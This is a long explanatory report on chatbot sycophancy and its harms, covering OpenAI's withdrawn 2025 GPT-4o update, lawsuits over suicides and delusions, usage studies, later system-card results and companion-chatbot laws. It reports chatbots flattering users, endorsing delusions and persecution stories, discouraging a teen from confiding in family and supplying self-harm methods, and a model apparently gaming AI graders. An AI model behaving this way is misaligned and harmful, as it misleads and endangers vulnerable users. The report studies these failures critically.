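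Submitting obviously bad plans makes the difference much easier to see, and many users did this that weekend. The crude flatterer would praise five bad plans in a row 77% of the time, and the candid chatbot about 0.03% of the time. People on Reddit and X were in effect running the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked, and they could compare results. Participants in an A/B test see only their own conversations, and most have no reason to make up an absurd question.

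People who read a screenshot of a chat are also judging an answer to someone else's prompt, whereas everyone in the A/B test was rating answers to their own. Shapira and colleagues suspect that having people rate answers to their own prompts encourages sycophancy, and so does John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes. Someone who has spent months on a plan may think "genius" is a fair description of it, while a stranger who reads the exchange sees a chatbot praising a bad idea.

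According to Lambert, many people at leading AI companies use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so their everyday experience differs from an ordinary user's. This may also have made it harder for OpenAI's staff to notice the problem.

The people who complained were not a random sample either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. According to VentureBeat, Jang said some people had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, especially for brainstorming and design. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether average ratings or daily returns fell after the launch. They may well have stayed high. If so, the A/B test correctly predicted how most people would react, and OpenAI withdrew the update because of a judgement that could not have come from such a test.

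### What a screenshot could not show

The update's flattery was crude, which helped people notice it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrote that people were discussing the model because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A more skilful sycophant would have been harder to detect. In the table, the subtle flatterer would praise five bad plans in a row only about 3% of the time, so most people who tried the experiment would see it object at least once and might conclude that it was honest. Its praise would still mislead them, because more than a third of the plans it praised would be bad.

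Flattery that builds up over weeks of private conversation is even harder to see from outside. Each answer may look reasonable, and a person who relies on the chatbot is unlikely to post the exchange as a joke. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress that spring, and many of the most serious cases became public only months later, through news reports and lawsuits.

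## How was slower harm to chatbot users found, and how large is it?

In March 2025, several weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew, Sam Altman and other company leaders received many puzzling emails about ChatGPT. The senders felt that it knew them better than any human did, and some believed it was revealing cosmic secrets. Altman passed the emails on to colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to the behaviour.

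The people who wrote in were thrilled with ChatGPT, so they would probably have counted as successes on any measure of approval. OpenAI had little else to alert it. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress.

Some OpenAI staff had seen the risk years earlier. In 2020, OpenAI's language model powered Replika, an app where people talk to an invented companion. Some users wrote on forums that they needed their companions in order to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the newspaper that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

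### What case reports can show

By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT had told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The rollback in April didn't end such conversations, because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the company didn't replace GPT-4o as the default model until August.

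Reports like these are good evidence of what a chatbot can write, especially when reporters have the transcript. It is a serious fault for a chatbot to tell someone that he lives in a simulation, even if he would have become ill anyway.

These cases are poor evidence of how many crises chatbots cause. Suppose 3 in 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so about 240,000 of them would have a first episode each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would probably talk to it while they were ill. Fifty cases can't show whether the real number is higher. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar people who didn't use a chatbot or who used a less flattering one.

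The fifty cases don't put an upper limit on the harm either, because reporters mostly hear about people who come forward or whose families do. For the same reason, they rarely hear about people a chatbot talked out of a crisis.

### The lawsuits

The best-known case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family, and that its final messages gave him instructions for a method. He died in April. His parents sued OpenAI that August (*Raine v. OpenAI*), and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

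OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

Both points could be true and the product could still be at fault. A chatbot can recommend a hotline many times and still undermine that advice, and a bad answer may more easily harm someone already at risk. But his history makes the cause harder to establish.

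In February 2026, a California court brought twelve cases against OpenAI together in San Francisco. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine's case among them. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on harming themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the lawyers' request, which describes eight of the cases. Five of these concern deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

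A related federal lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

More suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had led him to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. When KQED published the article on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

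Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. That charge concerns what OpenAI told consumers, so it should depend less on proving what caused a particular person's crisis. The states also cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent.

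### OpenAI's own estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed signs of serious trouble. The last column of the table converts these shares to numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
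| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones. Each figure for users covers one week, so the number of people who show a sign at some point in a year must be higher, unless the same people do so every week.

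OpenAI defined each kind of distress, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and used them to detect relevant conversations. It warns that detecting rare events produces false alarms, just as a test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The following invented examples show how much false alarms could matter. In each, the system flags 700 people in a million (0.07%).

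| People per million who really have symptoms | Share of them the system finds | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 100% | 0 | 700 |
| 500 | 80% | 300 | 700 |
| 1,200 | 50% | 100 | 700 |

OpenAI does not report how many cases its system misses or wrongly flags, so the true number could be well above or below the number flagged. OpenAI also says the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

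Even a perfect count would not measure harm, because some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. OpenAI gives no rate for comparable people who don't use ChatGPT, or for the same users before they started. Without such a comparison, the 0.07% figure is consistent with ChatGPT causing crises, having no effect, or attracting people who are already ill and helping some of them. The attachment figure differs slightly because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but it doesn't show how many of those people are worse off as a result.

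The figures also cover the wrong period for judging the sycophantic versions of GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed the conversations after it released GPT-5 in August, and that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusions. No comparable figure is public for the spring.

Altman concluded that serious problems affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the newspaper that this may understate the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI counted people whose messages showed symptoms in one week, whereas the professionals estimated how many people might be vulnerable to constant validation.

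### A month of daily conversations

OpenAI had begun studying its users' emotional well-being before the emails arrived. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran an experiment with 981 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment's results.

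The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss a set personal question each day, a set impersonal one, or whatever they liked.

People randomly assigned the engaging voice talked with the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, clearly more than the 4.4 minutes for people assigned to type. The table shows how the groups differed in well-being at the end of the month, and how heavier users differed from lighter ones.

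| Outcome | Voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice | Heavier use compared with lighter use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Problematic use | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| How people were sorted | At random | At random | By their own behaviour |

The differences in the first two columns are small. Voice reduced loneliness by about 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or roughly 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to the benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks. The differences are also weaker causal evidence than random assignment would normally give, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot. Voice made people talk longer, so the adjustment removes any effect it had through longer conversations. When the researchers allowed the effect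 of voice to vary with time spent, its advantages shrank or disappeared at high levels of use.

The third column received the most attention, but it shows only a correlation, because participants decided how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. Chatting may have replaced time with friends, or some people may have turned to the chatbot because their friendships or moods got worse during the month. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so they could have missed any change in the first few days.

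Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly on average across all the groups. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because everybody in the study used a chatbot. The experiment can therefore measure differences between ways of using ChatGPT, but not the effect of using it compared with not using it.

The study also provides little evidence about the heaviest users. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day and the most active one for 28 minutes, while some of the people in the news reports spent many hours a day with ChatGPT. A study of a thousand ordinary adults who are asked to talk for five minutes a day will include few people like them, if any.

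Other research has found benefits. Fang and colleagues cite studies in which short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and one that suggests chatbots may help prevent suicide. The experiment that compared talking to a chatbot with writing in a journal had a comparison group, which the month-long study lacked, but it measured mood immediately afterward. So the best evidence of benefit and the reports of the worst harm cover very different lengths of time, and often different kinds of people.

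### What one flattering conversation does

A shorter experiment can still test one step towards a later harm, such as whether flattering advice changes what a person intends to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the experiments in detail.

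In the first experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges had thought the narrator was in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either supported the narrator or agreed with the judges, and gave ratings as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much the sycophantic answers changed people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

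| Rating | Someone else's conflict | The person's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far the person was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for one conversation. Adjusting for people's personality, background and attitude to AI hardly changed them, so they don't seem to depend on a few unusually vulnerable participants. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain the effects.

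Although the sycophantic answers made participants less willing to make amends, participants rated them about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. A warning may not help much, because neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the answers came from an AI made a difference, according to The Decoder.

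It is less certain whether these people were worse off. The researchers deliberately used ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts in the second experiment, and the chatbot heard only one side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Because the researchers compared two chatbots, the results don't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from the other chatbot making them more willing to apologize. Participants reported their intentions immediately, so the ratings don't show whether anyone later apologized.

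The best-known figure from this research describes the chatbots rather than the participants. The Science paper reports that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presented this as a model being 49% more likely than a human to do so, but the paper's earlier version suggests that the gap is in percentage points. It reports a gap of 47% for general requests for advice, and a chart labels the gap as the difference from a human rate of 39%.

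| How to read "47% more" | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| As a relative increase | 39% | 57% |
| As percentage points | 39% | 86% |

Another part of the same chart labels differences from a human rate of 0%, and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. The chart's labels are therefore more likely to be in percentage points, which would mean that models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as the humans did. The wording of the Science paper's summary fits a relative increase better, so the press had good reason to read it that way.

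On either reading, the percentage leaves out most answers, because the researchers counted only those that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. For general advice, a typical model gave about 885 such answers to 3,027 questions, or 29%. The human answers came from advice columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, and may be blunter than a friend's.

A separate test used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models rated the writer as not at fault in 51% of these cases. The human rate is zero only because the researchers picked posts that people had condemned, but the result shows that the models often favoured the user despite a clear verdict against them.

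### Real conversations at Anthropic

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary chatbot use, whereas experiments have to create the situations they study and case reports cover only those that went badly enough for someone to notice. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot.

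The researchers looked for disempowerment. They count a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs about reality less accurate, leads the person to moral judgements that don't reflect their own values, or leads them to act against those values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no less able to live by their values. The researchers chose the three categories because each can lead people to do things they later regret, so the definition is close to the idea of welfare as a person's own considered judgement.

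A transcript rarely shows what someone believed or did afterwards, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. It was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health, so an average over all conversations understates the risk for people who ask for advice about their lives. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's, which counts users rather than conversations and uses narrower definitions.

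On a service with ten million conversations a day, one in 2,000 would be 5,000 a day. In some of the conversations the researchers found, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED" in capitals. In others, it called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. One group of users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and Claude supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before sending.

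Moderate or severe potential also became more common in conversations that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the researchers don't know whether the models were responsible. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

In the same feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than average, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. Subject matter could explain part of the difference. Meta's users were most likely to leave hearts in conversations about relationships and companionship, and if Claude's users are similar, personal conversations would get more thumbs-ups whether or not the advice was good.

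Some conversations contained evidence that harm had already happened. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and had acted on them. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A rating given when the user first reads a draft can't capture this regret, which comes later, perhaps after the other person has replied. Because the researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, they would see the regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it, and many people who regretted a message probably never told Claude.

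Sharma and colleagues think their results may reveal a weakness in training chatbots on short-term preferences. They found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. But they acknowledge another explanation, that people may simply want to defer. Someone who dreads writing to an estranged brother might be glad, even a year later, that a chatbot wrote the message. A thumbs-up from that person would look the same as one from somebody who later wished they had written it themselves.

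## How far did the fixes to chatbots go?

OpenAI promised a series of changes within eight days of launching the flattering update. On 29 April 2025, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction carried heavy weight, and that it would offer several default personalities. On 2 May, OpenAI added promises about how it would decide whether to release a model. The table sets each promise beside what has happened since. (A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model.)

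| Promise | What happened | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Give long-term satisfaction heavy weight | In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback | What it measures, and how much weight that has |
| Test for sycophancy before a launch | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 | Whether the test still affects launches; two system cards from 2026 have no section on it |
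| Let behaviour problems block a launch | OpenAI released an update in August 2026 despite a worse result on self-harm | What result would be bad enough |
| Run an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | OpenAI left itself free to decide when | How often it has run one |
| Explain even small updates, including their limitations | OpenAI has published safety results for several updates to its default models | Which changes in training produced the results |
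| Offer several personalities | Users could choose one by autumn 2025 | How the choice affects how often ChatGPT agrees |

The rollback was only a partial fix because, according to Altman, the March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose that version because restoring an older one would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

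A later Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), helps to explain why the March version also flattered people. ChatGPT was showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which answer they preferred. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Engineers kept relying on these choices in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. OpenAI was therefore already training on users' preferences when it added the thumbs-up signal in April, and removing the April update did not end that practice.

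### What OpenAI said it was optimizing for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It said that less time in the product was often "a sign it worked". But OpenAI also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

OpenAI also said it was working on better ways to tell whether ChatGPT helped people in the long run, so that it would rely less on their immediate reactions. This is the right distinction, but the company didn't name the new measure, and the only long-run measure it did name was return visits.

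The same post announced two changes. During long sessions, ChatGPT would now show a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break, with buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". This is much weaker than the limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which people chose in advance and mostly couldn't override. OpenAI also said ChatGPT would soon stop giving direct answers to questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and would help people weigh the decision instead. That could do more good, because ChatGPT would no longer give the confident yes that users reward with a thumbs-up. But it could still ask leading questions, and someone who wants a particular answer may find it in them.

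### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model on 7 August. On OpenAI's own test, the share of sycophantic answers fell from over 14% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional users, also found less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. One person rating the conversations wrote that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me".

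In October, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of its advice was "beautifully done", but that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better, but that it still responded poorly when people said they felt addicted to a chatbot.

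OpenAI's later tests show that GPT-5 also had serious faults when it came out. In October the company updated the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two versions on difficult conversations. The figures are the share of answers that a language model judged to comply with OpenAI's policies.

| Subject of the conversation | August version | October version |
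|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Possible delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

These gains probably overstate the improvement in ordinary use. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours any new model. Suppose an old and a new version each fail on 5% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up entirely of the old version's failures, the old version would score 0% and the new one about 95%, even though neither is better overall. OpenAI also estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%, which would still be a large improvement.

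Many users didn't want the safer model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints filling Reddit almost immediately. Some people had lost a tool their work depended on, and others something more like a friend. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user described how GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman said GPT-4o would come back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing the old models had been a mistake.

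In mid-October, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. GPT-5.1 followed in November with eight personalities. *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1's eight new personalities* reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that with more than 800 million users, the company had moved past a single style for everyone.

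### Two memos about growth

Meanwhile, OpenAI was worried about losing users to competitors. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

In early December, Altman went further and declared a "code red". He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, partly through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues explain that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to evaluations by professionals. They report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such feedback and could now benefit from it.

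Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. On that platform, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found by far the strongest preference for answers that agreed with invalid moral claims. A company that trains its model to win there could teach it to flatter users even if it doesn't train on thumbs-up ratings.

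The quoted parts of the memo don't fully support Tangermann's interpretation that OpenAI decided to pursue engagement even if it increased sycophancy. Users give negative feedback on broken code and wrong answers as well as on answers they don't want to hear, so "better use" could mean separating these kinds of feedback more carefully. Diplo's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that the next model scored higher than its predecessors on OpenAI's tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. But GPT-5.2 came out within days of the memo, too soon for the memo to have changed its training much.

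### Does a return visit show that ChatGPT helped?

OpenAI argues for counting return visits on the grounds that people come back to useful things. It also hopes they will subscribe "for the long haul", and paying every month is a more deliberate choice than sending another message. On this view, a company that helps people will keep them, so its interests match theirs.

The history of GPT-4o is the main evidence against this. Schechner and colleagues report that early versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices were hardly better on OpenAI's internal tests of subjects like science and reasoning. Yet they raised daily use so much that one person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". The April update that OpenAI withdrew had also brought people back more often. Critics conclude that OpenAI was measuring how well the model pleased people and calling that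 usefulness.

That conclusion is plausible but unproven. Tests of science and reasoning don't measure how well a chatbot suggests dinner, explains a letter from the tax office or keeps someone company, and users may have returned for those things. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen which users came back more often or what they did when they returned.

The growth figures are ambiguous too. The Information reports that growth slowed after GPT-5, which users found colder and less of an advance than they had expected. Growth then recovered, and OpenAI's leaders credited GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at work tasks. Because warmth and ability changed together, it's unclear from the recovery which one mattered. ChatGPT still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

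Whether a company counts daily or monthly users also affects what it rewards. Someone who uses ChatGPT to prepare for a job interview, gets the job and comes back four months later has been well served but counts as a daily user on very few days, while someone who asks it every night whether a former partner still cares counts every day. A monthly count treats these two people more equally, but the October goal was for daily users.

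### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because newer models now offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because only subscribers had access. If one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could use it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* points out that even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

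The Decoder also cites a further reason from a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and would rather move people to safer models. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. In October, Altman had said that some users loved the model and that it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

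More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. His account is no better as evidence of cause than the reports of harm, but there is no good reason to count those reports and ignore his. OpenAI had promised in October to keep the model for paying adults, and it broke that promise with 15 days' notice. After the first protest, Platformer had recommended that companies give at least several months' notice.

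### OpenAI's test results in 2026

OpenAI now tests its models in long simulated conversations, in which another model plays a difficult user and reacts to each answer. This improves on scoring single answers, because the company had admitted that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. The following results show how many messages per thousand broke OpenAI's policies. They come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update that replaced ChatGPT's default models.

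| Subject | Previous default model (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 9 | 19 |
| Emotional reliance | 11 | 39 |
| Self-harm | 33 | 99 |

All three got worse, though OpenAI considers only the increase for self-harm statistically significant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, released the same day, had similar scores. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so these rates are far above those in ordinary use.

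A small failure rate per answer can add up over a long conversation. If each answer failed independently, a conversation with 20 answers about emotional reliance would contain at least one failure 20% of the time with the June model and 55% with the August one. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

OpenAI released the update anyway. It said that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers on these subjects, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. In April 2025, OpenAI had also put good results from users ahead of a warning, but it had mainly looked at whether people liked the answers. This time it looked for bad answers in the user trials, which makes the decision easier to defend. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so only a very large trial could detect a change in how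 often ChatGPT handles them badly, and the card doesn't give the trial's size.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on six tests concerning users under 18, including one for emotional reliance. It also contains a rule, covering users of all ages, that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". By then OpenAI had behaviour tests that could block a model's use inside the company, but it introduced them because of Astra's hacking abilities rather than how Astra behaved with users.

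Neither the August card nor the September one has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the results. The published tests cover emotional reliance and mental illness, which are the most dangerous cases, but they would miss a chatbot that praises weak business plans or takes the user's side in every argument. Those were the faults people noticed in April 2025, and Cheng and colleagues found them in models from several companies.

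Altman was still unhappy with ChatGPT's manner in November 2026. After the release of GPT-6.2, he wrote that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complained that the new model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. If he is right, the automated ratings that replaced users' ratings are an imperfect proxy too.

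### Independent tests of long conversations

Researchers have also tested several companies' models with simulated delusional users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) reports that one earlier tester, Paech, found that every model he tried reinforced delusions to some extent. It criticizes this and similar studies for not using real conversations. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto et al., 2026), for example, took the conversation history for its tests from a single simulated chat. A simulated user may give up a delusion more or less easily than a real user would, which would distort the result.

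Test results also depend on how researchers connect to a chatbot. Most tests use the API, a channel through which software sends prompts directly to a model, because it is quick and easy to automate. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between answers through the API and answers in the ordinary chat window. A good score in an automated test may therefore not reflect the answers the public gets.

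The audit also found that two conversations could have nearly the same average level of a harmful behaviour but develop very differently. One chatbot might go along with a delusion at first and then challenge it, while another starts carefully and ends by endorsing it. The second probably leaves the person worse off. GPT-5 sometimes challenged and endorsed a delusion at the same time, and a rater noted that one answer had "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence".

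Flattery may not be the main thing that keeps such conversations going. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how users and chatbots influence each other from message to message, and the strongest influence it found was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a chatbot has told someone that he discovered a new law of physics, its later messages tend to be consistent with that claim. Training a model to flatter less should make the first endorsement rarer, but it might do little once the chatbot has endorsed a false belief. Starting a new chat would help more, unless the chatbot's memory carries the belief over.

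### Can an instruction stop a chatbot from flattering?

The easiest fix is to change the chatbot's instructions. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), reports on a simulation at Georgia Tech in which a one-sentence instruction not to simply agree cut the answers that went along with delusions by 73.8%. That is a large reduction, but about a quarter of those answers remained. If a chatbot went along with a delusion in 40 answers out of 100 before the change, it would still do so in about 10 afterward.

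Who writes the instruction matters too. People who want criticism can ask for it, but someone who believes a chatbot has chosen him to receive cosmic secrets is unlikely to. A company can add the instruction for everyone, as OpenAI did as a stopgap on the Sunday night before the rollback.

Making a chatbot stick to the truth also helps less than one might expect. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that forcing a sycophantic chatbot to be factual reduces delusional spirals but doesn't eliminate them. A chatbot can mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to mention. Suppose someone gives a conspiracy theory a 10% chance of being right, and there are ten relevant facts. Five of them are twice as likely if the theory is true, and the other five are half as likely. Together they cancel out. If the chatbot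 mentions only the five that support the theory, and the person doesn't allow for the selection, the calculation is:

Odds after five facts = (0.1 / 0.9) × 2⁵ = 3.56

Odds of 3.56 to 1 correspond to a probability of 78%. The person has gone from doubting the theory to believing it without hearing anything false.

Developers can also overcorrect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to resist users can make it worse at changing its mind when it should. If every objection in a test is wrong, a chatbot that never gives way will get a perfect score, even though it would also insist on a misread dose after a nurse pointed out the mistake. A useful test needs both correct and incorrect objections, and should reward the chatbot for telling them apart.

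### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It defines them broadly as systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if users could otherwise be misled, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default suggest a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human.

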